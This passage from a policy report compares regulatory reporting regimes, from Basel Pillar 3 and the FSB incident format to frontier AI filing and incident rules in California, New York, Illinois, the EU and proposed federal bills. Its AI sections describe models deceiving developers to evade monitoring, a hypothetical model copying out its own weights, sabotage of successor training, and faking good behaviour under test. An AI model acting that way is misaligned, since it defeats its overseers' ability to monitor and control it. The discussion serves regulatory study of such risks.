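The Basel standards already let banks avoid some repetition. Instead of repeating a flexible table, a bank may cite the page and paragraph of another document that contains it. A bank may do the same for a fixed template only if the other document contains equivalent information about the same group of companies, the bank is legally required to publish that document, and the supervisor faces legal limits on asking for the same information twice. The bank must also have checked the other document at least as carefully as its Pillar 3 report.

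The EBA gives reported figures a shared set of definitions. Its data point model describes each cell in a template by what it measures, the kind of asset it covers, and its unit. If a public template and a supervisory return both include CET1 capital, software can recognise the two cells as the same item. Regulation Tomorrow's *Draft ITS amending Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/3172* (2026) reports that the EBA will extend the model to new disclosures on environmental and social risks and plans to update a tool that matches disclosures to supervisory returns.

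Banks' public reports now also go to one place, the EBA's Pillar 3 data hub, which opened in January 2026. The EBA (2026) called it the first single platform with public access to prudential information from all institutions in the European Economic Area. Large banks submit their reports themselves. Forvis Mazars' *The Pillar 3 Data Hub* explains that, for reporting dates from March 2026, they must send a report to the hub before publishing it anywhere else. The hub helps readers of the reports more than the banks that write them. Like the shared portal proposed for AI safety reports, it changes where a document goes but not what it must contain.

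Small banks would have one less filing to make under a plan described in *What is Pillar 3 Data Hub (P3DH)?* by Regnology, which sells reporting software and so has an interest in the subject. The EBA would calculate these banks' public disclosures from the supervisory data they already report, and publish the results for them. A regulator can do this only if the private return already contains the figures and defines them as the public disclosure does. An AI regulator could not yet produce a transparency report from a developer's confidential summary, because both consist mainly of the developer's own prose.

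Merging the underlying requirements takes longer. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks of the euro area collect statistics on lending, deposits and securities, and countries add their own requirements. The central banks' Integrated Reporting Framework would replace much of this with one harmonized set of requirements. In a June press release, the ECB (2026) scheduled a public consultation on the draft regulation for the second half of 2027, a one-year pilot from the second quarter of 2030, and official reporting from the second quarter of 2031.

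BANKING.VISION's *IReF*, an industry blog post written before those dates came out, still gave the end of 2029 as the official start. The project has therefore slipped by about a year and a half, even though the participants share a currency and a central banking system. Reporting will also increase in the first year, because the new reporting will begin with a one-year parallel phase, according to Latvijas Banka's *European Central Bank announces key milestones for implementation of Integrated Reporting Framework* (2026). The framework covers statistical reporting, and the ECB has so far only studied how closely to align it with one set of supervisory returns.

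Nobody appears to have published a measured saving from either European project. The ECB released its first report on the framework's costs and benefits in December 2021 and several more by April 2024, according to its *Integrated Reporting Framework (IReF)*. The framework does not start until 2031, so banks cannot yet measure savings from it. The data hub has operated for less than a year, and large banks have spent part of that time adapting their internal processes to it.

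## A common incident report in finance and in frontier AI

Euro-area banks will wait until 2031 for their merged statistical reports. Financial authorities have moved faster on a much smaller document, the report a bank sends when its systems fail or are hacked. In April 2025 they completed a common international format for it after about 18 months of work with industry.

A common incident report is an easier place to start than a common dossier because the authorities don't have to agree on how risky a product is. The report is short and describes something that has already happened. If a bank's payment system goes down, every regulator wants to know when it failed, who lost access and what the bank is doing about it, and the answers are the same for all of them. Duplication also does more harm here than in a routine filing, because the staff filling in several forms may be the ones who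 should be fixing the fault.

### The Financial Stability Board's format

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its decisions do not bind them. The FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) defines 87 items of information in four groups: who is reporting and to whom, what happened, what harm it did, and what caused it. FIRE covers all operational incidents, so a bank can use it for a flood or a failed computer system as well as a cyberattack. Authorities may leave out 39 of the items. The others become compulsory in stages:

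| Phase | Compulsory items | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report | 19 | Contact details, status, title, description, severity |
| Intermediate report | 33 | Type of incident, how the bank discovered it, services and customers affected, actions taken and planned |
| Final report | 48 | Causes, lessons, remedies |

Fifteen of the first 19 items are administrative, such as the report's language and a contact's phone number. Only the status, title, description and severity are about the incident itself. The FSB kept the first report short because a bank knows little at that point and has more urgent work to do. An authority can make optional items compulsory, but it should not add new ones if it wants to align fully with FIRE.

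FIRE records an event and its cause in separate fields, while many existing forms combine them. For example, "phishing" describes how an attacker got in, while "data breach" describes what happened next. A bank may know about a breach on the first day but need weeks to find the cause, and separate fields let it report the breach without guessing the cause.

The format also has two severity fields, one for the bank's own internal rating and one for a common scale from "nil" to "extreme". The common scale depends mainly on how far the response has escalated. An incident is "medium" once the bank activates its crisis arrangements, and "high" once its most senior crisis team takes charge. AI developers could use a scale like this without first agreeing on how to measure harm. But a company could make an incident look milder by keeping it away from senior managers.

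The FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) taxonomy package* (2025) contains a machine-readable version of the format, built with the data point method that the European Banking Authority uses for bank reports. Software can use it to check, for example, that a bank has not entered a resolution time earlier than the incident's start. The package includes a version in XBRL, a common language for digital financial reports, but the BIS's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026) notes that authorities may choose another machine-readable format.

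### One report, several deadlines

Under FIRE, each authority keeps its own deadline and threshold for reporting. A FIRE report lists its current recipients, the authorities that received earlier reports on the same incident, and the reason the bank is reporting to each of them.

Suppose a bank must report any serious outage to authority A within a day, but to authority B only if losses exceed $1 million. The bank sends its initial report to A. Three days later its losses exceed $1 million, so it sends the initial report to B and lists A as an earlier recipient. When the bank has more to report, it sends one intermediate report to both. If A has an agreement to share information with authority C, A can forward the report, and C can see that it came from A.

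The bank writes and updates one account of the outage but still sends it to authorities at different times. It can send several of them an identical report only when they are all at the same phase.

The United Kingdom is the clearest example of uptake so far. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets. They had planned to require three separate reports per incident. Under the PRA's *PS7/26* (2026), a firm will instead fill in one form over three phases and can submit it to both regulators at once. The PRA changed the form's fields to reflect the final version of FIRE, and the FCA rewrote its definitions of "open", "resolved" and "closed" incidents to bring them closer to FIRE's.

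Deadlines differ even within the UK. A firm should normally submit the first phase of its report within 24 hours of deciding that an incident meets the threshold, and the last within 30 working days of resolving it. Payment firms have only four hours from detection, according to the law firm TLT's summary, *FCA and PRA publish final rules on operational incident reporting*.

The UK rules take effect on 18 March 2027, so nobody can yet measure how much time the shared form saves. Several firms told the PRA that its original proposal might cost more than it was worth. The PRA replied that the firms had provided no new figures and that its later changes had made the rules cheaper to follow. The FSB plans a workshop in 2027 to review experience with FIRE.

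The single form also covers only financial regulators, so a company could still have to fill in four forms for one incident. The FCA's *Reporting operational incidents* tells firms that they may need to report a cyber incident to the National Cyber Security Centre, a suspected crime to the national fraud reporting service, and a data breach to the data protection regulator within 72 hours.

### What counts as an AI incident

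Frontier developers have fewer authorities to notify, but those authorities disagree about what an incident is. California requires reports of a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.
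- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's. The EU Code of Practice instead uses the term "serious incident", which covers serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Stealing a copy of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is harmed.

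Each definition covers incidents that the other does not. If a model gives a patient dangerous medical advice and the patient dies, the EU Code may require a report. The state laws probably would not, since the developer had not lost control of the model and a single death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. Under the state laws, a model that tricks its developer's monitoring system can cause a critical safety incident without harming anyone, but the EU list does not include deception as such.

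The deadlines differ as well:

| | First report due | Required in the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model |
| New York | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | The same four items |
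| Illinois | 72 hours | Closely modelled on California's |
| EU Code | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the other harms | Seven items |

Morrison Foerster described New York's four items and when its 72-hour period starts. In all three states, a developer must warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California and New York may also designate a federal reporting rule that a developer can follow instead.

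California allows but does not require developers to amend their reports when they learn more. An EU signatory must send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

On 4 November 2025, the European Commission published a form for reporting serious AI incidents (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Developers can use it to show that they have met their duty under the AI Act. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the nine items a developer must eventually report: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response, the developer's recommendations for the authorities, an analysis of the root cause, and any related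 patterns, such as earlier near misses. The developer reports what it knows and records what is missing.

The form is less developed than FIRE. The Commission issued it as PDF and Word files, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), whereas the FSB also provided a data model and automatic checks. act legal expected a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, but evidently did not find one. The AI Office could presumably work out the stage from the text, but a second authority that received the report later would find this harder.

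### A theft discovered on a Monday

Suppose the developer of Model A from the earlier count discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027 that someone copied the model's weights over the weekend. The New York and Illinois laws will be in force by then. The dates below are based on calendar days, with no extension for weekends, and on the assumption that New York and Illinois apply California's definition.

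| What the developer learns | New York and Illinois | EU Code | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Monday: an outsider copied the weights, and nobody has come to harm | No report | Saturday 6 February | No report |
| On Monday: the model copied its own weights out by deceiving the monitoring system, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Thursday 4 February, 9 a.m. | Saturday 6 February | Tuesday 16 February |
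| At noon on Wednesday 10 February: someone used the outsider's stolen copy in an attack that killed one person | Saturday 13 February, noon | Saturday 20 February for the death, in addition to the report on the theft | Thursday 25 February |

In the first case only the EU gets a report, so a common format would save the developer no work. If one of the world's most capable models were stolen from a company in New York, the incident law would not require the company to tell the state. Unlike a common form, common rules on what counts as an incident would change that.

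The 24-hour warning has a similar gap. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger, but an outsider's theft becomes a critical safety incident only once it has led to death or injury. Read literally, the law would not require a warning on Monday even if the thieves had announced an attack for Tuesday. A sensible developer would call the police anyway. If the thieves were threatening to strike again after the death, the developer would have until noon on Thursday 11 February to warn a suitable authority.

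A common format becomes useful in the second and third cases, because all four jurisdictions need a report. If Illinois requires the same four items as California and New York, the developer would have to provide:

| Information | Three states | EU |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Yes | First report |
| What happened | Yes | First report |
| Why it qualifies as a critical safety incident | Yes | No |
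| Whether it involved internal use of the model | Yes | No |
| Model, harm and victims, evidence, response, recommendations to authorities | No | First report |
| Root cause and related patterns | No | By the final report |

Four separate first reports would need 19 answers: four for each of three states and seven for the EU. A shared form would need nine. The developer would write the dates and the account of the theft once for everyone, the two state items once for all three states, and five more items for the EU. It would add two more EU items later, for a total of 11.

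Writing ten fewer answers saves the developer little work, especially since it could have copied most of them. The greater benefit is probably consistency. What a company knows changes quickly after a theft, and if it maintains four documents, it may tell New York that the intruder had access for two days and later tell California five. With one record and a list of recipients, each authority can see which version it has and who else received it.

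In the third case, the developer could meet every deadline for reporting the death by sending its account to all four jurisdictions by noon on 13 February. The three states would receive it as an initial report, and the AI Office, which already knew about the theft, would receive it as a further report. The developer might still prefer to use California's extra 12 days to establish the facts, and a common format would allow that.

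Only the EU then requires regular follow-up. If the developer sent its report on the theft on 6 February, the first update would be due by 6 March. If it resolved the incident on 31 March, the final report would be due by 30 May. The developer could send the same final report to the states with almost no extra work, although California would not require it.

With more recipients, the report could also leak from more places. A report of a theft may describe a security hole the company has not yet closed. The FSB recommends that authorities protect incident reports as carefully as other sensitive information, including when forwarding them. The states already keep incident reports confidential, but a shared AI form would still need a way to withhold technical details from recipients who don't need them.

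### International alignment and the single-entry point

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has developed a common reporting framework for AI incidents. So far, the EU has promised to follow it only for incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems, a label the AI Act applies to systems with particular sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. In September 2025, the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation presented draft guidance and a separate form for these incidents. Providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, whereas frontier developers report to the AI Office.

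According to the draft guidance, the EU's monitoring of these incidents will align with the OECD framework "wherever possible". But Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the guidance does not cover reports on general-purpose models. The EU will therefore have two AI incident forms of its own, and the commitment to align with the OECD does not cover the one that frontier developers use.

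The EU is also trying to reduce the number of places where companies report cybersecurity and data incidents. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single EU-level entry point for these reports as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Like the portal proposed for state AI safety reports, the entry point would not by itself change the definitions or deadlines in the separate laws.

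The member states' governments rejected the single portal on 21 October 2026, when they agreed their negotiating position in the Council of the EU. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want each country to have its own entry point because national laws differ. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that the governments would keep an information point at EU level and provide for more harmonised and cross-border notification. Neither article lists AI Act incident reports among those the entry points would handle. If the thieves in the example had also taken customers' personal data, the developer could therefore have to report the data breach through a national entry point and the stolen weights to the AI Office.

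In June 2026, the Council gave final approval to simplified rules on AI itself, which the EU handled separately, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The entry points are much further from becoming law. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its position when the Council announced its own in October, and negotiations between the two cannot begin until Parliament does.

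## Attempts to make one AI filing serve several regulators

A frontier developer must produce frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries even if it never has an incident. People have tried all three remedies on these documents. The state laws contain limited forms of recognition, researchers have drafted common formats, and members of Congress have proposed a single set of federal rules that would replace the state ones.

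### Federal rules in place of state ones

California's SB 53, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, contains an equivalence clause, which treats a developer as compliant if it meets another, designated law or standard. The state's Office of Emergency Services may, by regulation, designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal rule must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its incident reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It does not have to require reports to California.

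A developer that wants to use the clause declares this to the office. California then treats the developer as compliant with the state's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal rule. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law. For example, if the office designates a federal rule with a 10-day deadline and a developer that has opted in reports an incident on day 12, the developer has violated California law, even though the state's own deadline is 15 days.

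The office must revoke the designation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions. The SEC, by contrast, left itself free to choose when to reconsider its 2007 decision to accept foreign companies' accounts prepared under international standards.

New York can also designate a federal rule for incident reports. Neither state's clause would reduce the fourteen routine filings that Model A's developer will owe in January 2028, because those filings don't include incident reports.

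In SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly wrote a broader clause:

| | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | The agency may designate a federal rule, by regulation | The agency must designate at least one, on its website |
| Incident reporting under the federal rule | Substantially equivalent or stricter | Substantially equivalent or stricter |
| Treatment of catastrophic risk | The rule must be intended to address it | The rule must be intended to address it in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois law |
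| Independent audits | Not needed | The rule must require them, on terms substantially equivalent or stricter |
| What the developer is excused from | The incident-reporting section | The whole Act |

On the broadest reading, the Illinois clause could replace all five filings that Model A's developer will owe there in January 2028, reducing the total from fourteen to nine, plus whatever the federal rule required. But the developer counts as compliant only "to the extent" that it meets the federal rule, and the conditions do not mention a public framework or a transparency report. If a federal rule did not require these documents, a court might have to decide whether the developer still owed them to Illinois.

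Congress has passed no frontier AI law, so California and Illinois have little to designate. This is a harder problem for Illinois, whose agency "shall" designate at least one federal rule from 1 January 2027 and can only choose a rule that requires outside audits. California could designate federal guidance. Neither state may designate a foreign law, so a developer cannot satisfy either state's requirements by complying with the EU Code.

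### An Illinois bill that would accept the EU Code

As introduced, Illinois SB 3444, the proposed Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, would shield a developer from liability if its model caused or materially enabled "critical harm". The bill defines this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from certain weapons or from conduct by the model that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol, followed it, and published a transparency report when it released the model.

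A developer with a broadly similar protocol could meet these conditions by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. It could also sign an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. Another provision would accept compliance with a similar framework in another state.

Under the EU route, a developer must agree to be bound by the EU requirements, but the bill, unlike California's clause, does not state what happens if the developer later breaks them. A developer using the federal route would have to certify its agreement to the state Attorney General, but the bill requires no such certification for the EU route. The public could also get less information under this route, because the bill otherwise calls for a published report, while the Code requires at most a public summary.

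These gaps would matter more than in an ordinary filing law, because the recognition determines whether people harmed in a catastrophe can sue. The equivalence clause in SB 315, the law Illinois did enact, includes neither the EU Code nor other states' laws.

### One report on internal use

The most detailed common format so far covers models that developers use inside their own companies. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sets out a report meant to satisfy California, New York and the EU. All three regimes are vague about what such a report should include. The state laws require a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use but hardly describe what it should contain.

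Internal use can be riskier than public release. Companies often run their strongest models internally for weeks or months before release, giving them access to company code and training systems. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters applied to public versions.

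Delaney and colleagues divide the danger into two threats. In autonomous misbehaviour, the model takes harmful action on its own initiative, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. In an insider threat, an employee or contractor misuses, steals or tampers with the model. Either could lead to sabotaged research, a catastrophic attack or a stolen copy of the weights. For each threat, the developer presents evidence on three factors, which are familiar from detective stories:

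| | Means: could they cause the harm? | Motive: are they inclined to? | Opportunity: could they do it undetected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Scores on software and AI research tasks; ability to hide its reasoning | Behaviour when it appears to be unmonitored; cases of cheating on tasks | Its permissions; the share of known bad behaviour that monitors catch |
| An insider | How much more the model helps with weapons or hacking than public models do | Background checks; records of security violations | How many people have each kind of access; logging and approvals |

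The developer combines the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe to use. Arguments that a model lacks the means to do harm weaken as models improve. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity need regular testing, because monitoring can fail in unforeseen ways. The paper predicts that motive will matter most in the long run, once models have both the skill and the access to do harm. Motive is also among the hardest parts of the safety case to check, since models sometimes fake good behaviour under test.

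The legal requirements overlap only partly:

| Subject | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Periodic summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable |
| Use | Framework must cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company | Past and expected uses, including work on other models |
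| Safeguards | Framework must cover the risk of a model getting around oversight | Description of all security mitigations, with protection against insiders and against models that copy themselves out |
| Timing | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Before the model goes on the EU market |

A report detailed enough for the EU should therefore be more than enough for the states. It should also satisfy Illinois's SB 315, which became law after the paper came out but requires the same summary on the same default schedule.

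Delaney and colleagues call the EU's coverage of internal use arguable, because the AI Act does not specify whether such use is in scope. They rely partly on the Code's glossary, which counts a signatory's own use of a model as "use". Timing is also a problem. A company might use a model internally for months before releasing it in Europe, or never release it there. It would owe the states summaries throughout, but the Code's deadline for a Model Report might not arrive.

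The paper's schedule is also stricter than the state laws. A developer sends an update within 14 days if an internal system is riskier than anything it has released and weakens the existing safety case. Otherwise, it reports every three months. A system may be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a way that makes bad motives harder to rule out. Suppose the developer of Model A sends its summaries on 15 February 2027 and starts using a much stronger successor internally on 1 March. The regulators would have a new safety case by 15 March under the paper's schedule, but might hear nothing until 15 May under the state laws.

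The common format could ask for too little in one respect. It requires a developer to show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools. The Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model, a broad class that includes frontier models. A developer would therefore have less risk to report if a textbook already contained the same dangerous instructions, but not if a rival's chatbot provided them. A developer could make a sound safety case under the common format and still have a catastrophic risk to disclose in Illinois.

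Delaney and colleagues recommend putting the insider-threat evidence in a separate confidential annex, since a description of who can access the weights would help a thief. The rest could form the basis of a public summary. They also want developers to present the best counterarguments to their own conclusions and to explain any evidence they leave out. These are good rules for a safety case, but a company's lawyers may be reluctant to send those counterarguments to a government that can fine it.

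The format has no official standing. Delaney and colleagues hope that regulators, or an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, will turn it into standard templates. They add that reporting helps only if regulators can assess what they receive.

### Making test results readable elsewhere

Safety cases and transparency reports both rely on tests, which developers describe in different ways. STREAM, a 2025 standard that Delaney and colleagues recommend, covers how developers should report tests for chemical and biological risks in their model reports, so that readers can compare companies.

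AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside testers' independence, access to the model and openness about their work, according to Christoph (2026) in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*. Large developers must disclose in state transparency reports how far third-party evaluators were involved, but this could mean anything from an afternoon with a chat window to a month with the full model. AEF-1 would make that disclosure more informative.

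Christoph proposed that the European AI Office require a standard evaluation summary in every Model Report. It would state:

- which version of the model the evaluators tested, and who they were
- what access they had, from the model's answers alone ("black-box") to its inner workings ("white-box")
- how they tried to draw out the model's abilities
- which statistical methods they used
- which hazards they covered, and the known limits of the tests

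A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then check the evaluation against its own standard without ordering another evaluation. Christoph wanted the template in place before enforcement of the EU rules began in August 2026.

Testing details such as the number of attempts allowed can change the meaning of a score. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a dangerous laboratory problem on each independent attempt. A company that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 20%. A company that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both figures are accurate for the same model. With a common summary, a regulator could see why they differ, although it would still have to decide which one matters.

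Like the common drug dossier, Christoph's summary standardizes how companies report evidence but leaves the choice of tests open. Christoph defends this by arguing that different methods can reveal different risks. But a regulator may fully understand one company's evaluation and still be unable to compare it with another's. Drug regulators had spent years agreeing on methods before they agreed on a layout, whereas AI evaluation methods are developing faster than the standards that would make their results comparable.

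RAND researchers have suggested an EU task force to work on such standards. It would look for tests that measure what they are supposed to, remain valid outside the laboratory, give the same result when repeated and can be reused by other regulators. Christoph notes that qualified evaluators are scarce, which is another reason to let several governments use one evaluation.

Governments can already discuss this in an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, whose ten members include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan. Christoph wanted the network to agree on the minimum contents of an evaluation report. That would be much easier than agreeing on common safety thresholds, and useful even if the members never agreed on those.

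### What developers already reuse

The OECD runs a broader common reporting format for the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. Developers voluntarily answer one questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025. A company can reuse its answers elsewhere, but they do not replace any of Model A's fourteen filings. California and Illinois could not designate the questionnaire as equivalent, because their equivalence clauses accept only federal rules.

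The system card, the long report that many developers publish with a new model, may be a more practical common document. Illinois allows a developer to include its transparency report in a system card or model card. A federal bill, H.R. 8094, would let a commission accept such a card as meeting some or all of the bill's disclosure duties, according to the text on GovInfo. If other governments did the same, a developer could publish one card containing every required item. Regulators would still have to find those items, because neither provision sets a common order for them.

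Standing frameworks also started as company documents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published that September, came out before any of the three state laws took effect. CSIS found that the state proposals that became law were the more modest ones, which mirrored industry practice. A company should therefore be able to adapt its existing framework to all three laws fairly easily.

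Anthropic nevertheless separated its legal document from its voluntary one. In December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. A company has an obvious reason to do this, because promises in a compliance document create legal risk. Under SB 315, for example, a large developer can be fined for failing to comply with its own framework. Lawyers will therefore want the compliance document to promise less than the voluntary policy. Even with identical laws everywhere, a company might keep two frameworks, and states might be unable to enforce the more ambitious one.

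### Federal bills that would replace the state filings

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues from both parties on 23 July 2026. It would create a "uniform national standard" for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

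The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a set of filings much like the states'. A large developer would publish a framework and a transparency report, undergo an annual audit, register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. A developer would count as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards continuously.

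The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in these areas. The word "new" leaves some room for argument about laws already in force, but the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If the bill displaced them completely, the count for Model A's developer in January 2028 would change like this:

| | Under current law | Under the FRONTIER Act |
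|---|---|---|
| EU filings | 2 | 2 |
| State filings | 12 | 0 |
| Federal filings | 0 | 5 |
| Total filings | 14 | 7 |
| Different documents to write | 8 | 7 |

The number of filings would halve, but the company would write only one fewer document, because most of the state filings are copies. The number of recipients might not fall much either, because state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports. They could also enforce the federal law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

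The greater change would be in substance. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and to set criteria for when a modified model needs a new report. The state laws largely leave both to developers. The bill also counts any unauthorized access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. The developer in the earlier example would therefore have had to report Monday's theft to the federal government, though not to the states.

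The outside organisations would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Even applying the same rule, two assessors could weigh the same model's benefits and dangers very differently, as banks did with the risks of the same loans.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for that speed by leaving the details to an official who can revise them. A single federal standard would still end the states' experiments, and with them the chance to compare Illinois's regime, which has audits, with New York's, which does not.

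The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. State law may partly address the second objection. The summary does not list whistleblower protection among the subjects closed to the states, so Illinois's provisions could survive, although they refer to violations of the Illinois Act.

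Preemption, or federal law overriding state law, has been the hardest issue to settle. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The first draft from Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The summary of the FRONTIER Act gives no expiry date for its preemption.

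Other proposals compete with it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government stop unsafe releases. On 19 November, three House members published an outline for another bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

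None of this is likely to help developers by January. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced and lists no later action as of September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends two days later. Sponsors can reintroduce them, but developers will have to start filing under the state laws in the meantime.

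## What a shared frontier AI filing would contain

A frontier developer could write most of its EU and state filings from one set of evidence, but nobody has published a format for doing so. This report's own draft, below, combines items that the state laws and the EU Code already require with evaluation fields that researchers have proposed. No regulator has endorsed it.

### Twenty-two items compared

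The EU items come from two documents. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists what goes into the framework and the Model Report. The Model Documentation Form, part of the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), covers basic facts about a model, which a developer must have ready at release but send to the AI Office only on request. The state items come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and its New York and Illinois counterparts.

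In the table, "common" means one entry could serve all four governments unchanged. "Reword" means the governments cover the same subject but in different detail or scope.

| Item | EU | States | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | Form | Transparency report | Common |
| Output types, such as text or images | Form | Transparency report | Common |
| Intended uses and restrictions | Form | Transparency report | Common |
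| Company and contact details | Form; public contact point | Transparency report | Reword |
| Danger thresholds | Framework: measurable tiers | Framework: thresholds of the developer's choice | Reword |
| Risk assessments and results | Model Report: in full, with at least five random samples from each relevant test | Transparency report: summaries | Reword |
| Outside evaluators | Model Report: their reports, their access and why the developer chose them | Transparency report: how far they took part | Reword |
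| Safeguards | Model Report: every safeguard and its limits | Framework: how the developer applies them | Reword |
| Security of the weights | Model Report: likely attackers and every protective measure | Framework: security practices | Reword |
| Internal use | Model Report: past and expected uses | Internal-use summary; framework | Reword |
| Management responsibility | Framework | Framework | Reword |
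| Incident response | Framework, in outline | Framework | Reword |
| Reviews and changes | Framework and Model Report: change log | Framework: reasons for material changes | Reword |
| Use of published standards | Model Report: for security | Framework | Reword |
| Exact identifier and proof of authenticity | Form | None | EU only |
| Design, training data, computation and energy use | Form | None | EU only |
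| Rules the model should follow | Model Report | None | EU only |
| Why the remaining risk is acceptable | Model Report | None; framework covers the general decision process | EU only |
| Risk forecasts and six-month plans | Framework; Model Report | None | EU only |
| Supported languages | No separate item | Transparency report | States only |
| Ownership | None | Disclosure statement (New York, Illinois) | States only |
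| Compliance audit | None | Audit report (Illinois) | States only |

Only three of the 22 items can be shared without changes, and none of those reveals much about how dangerous the model is. Another eleven need rewording. The EU version is usually longer, so a developer could write that first and shorten it for the states.

Some of the EU-only items would also help the states. For example, the EU form includes the amount of computation used in training. A state transparency report can omit this figure, even though the state laws' threshold depends on it.

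The EU Code and California's law also cover different risks. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists harmful manipulation only under the EU Code, and murder, assault, extortion and theft committed autonomously by an AI system only under California's law.

Even "cyberattack", which is on both lists, has two meanings. Under the state laws, an attack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, while the EU Code also covers help for human attackers. Suppose a model can find security holes for a skilled hacker but can't run an attack alone. Its developer might have a serious cyber risk to report under the EU Code but none under the state laws, based on the same test results. A shared filing can present the evidence once, but it needs a separate conclusion under each law.

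### Six modules and an extension

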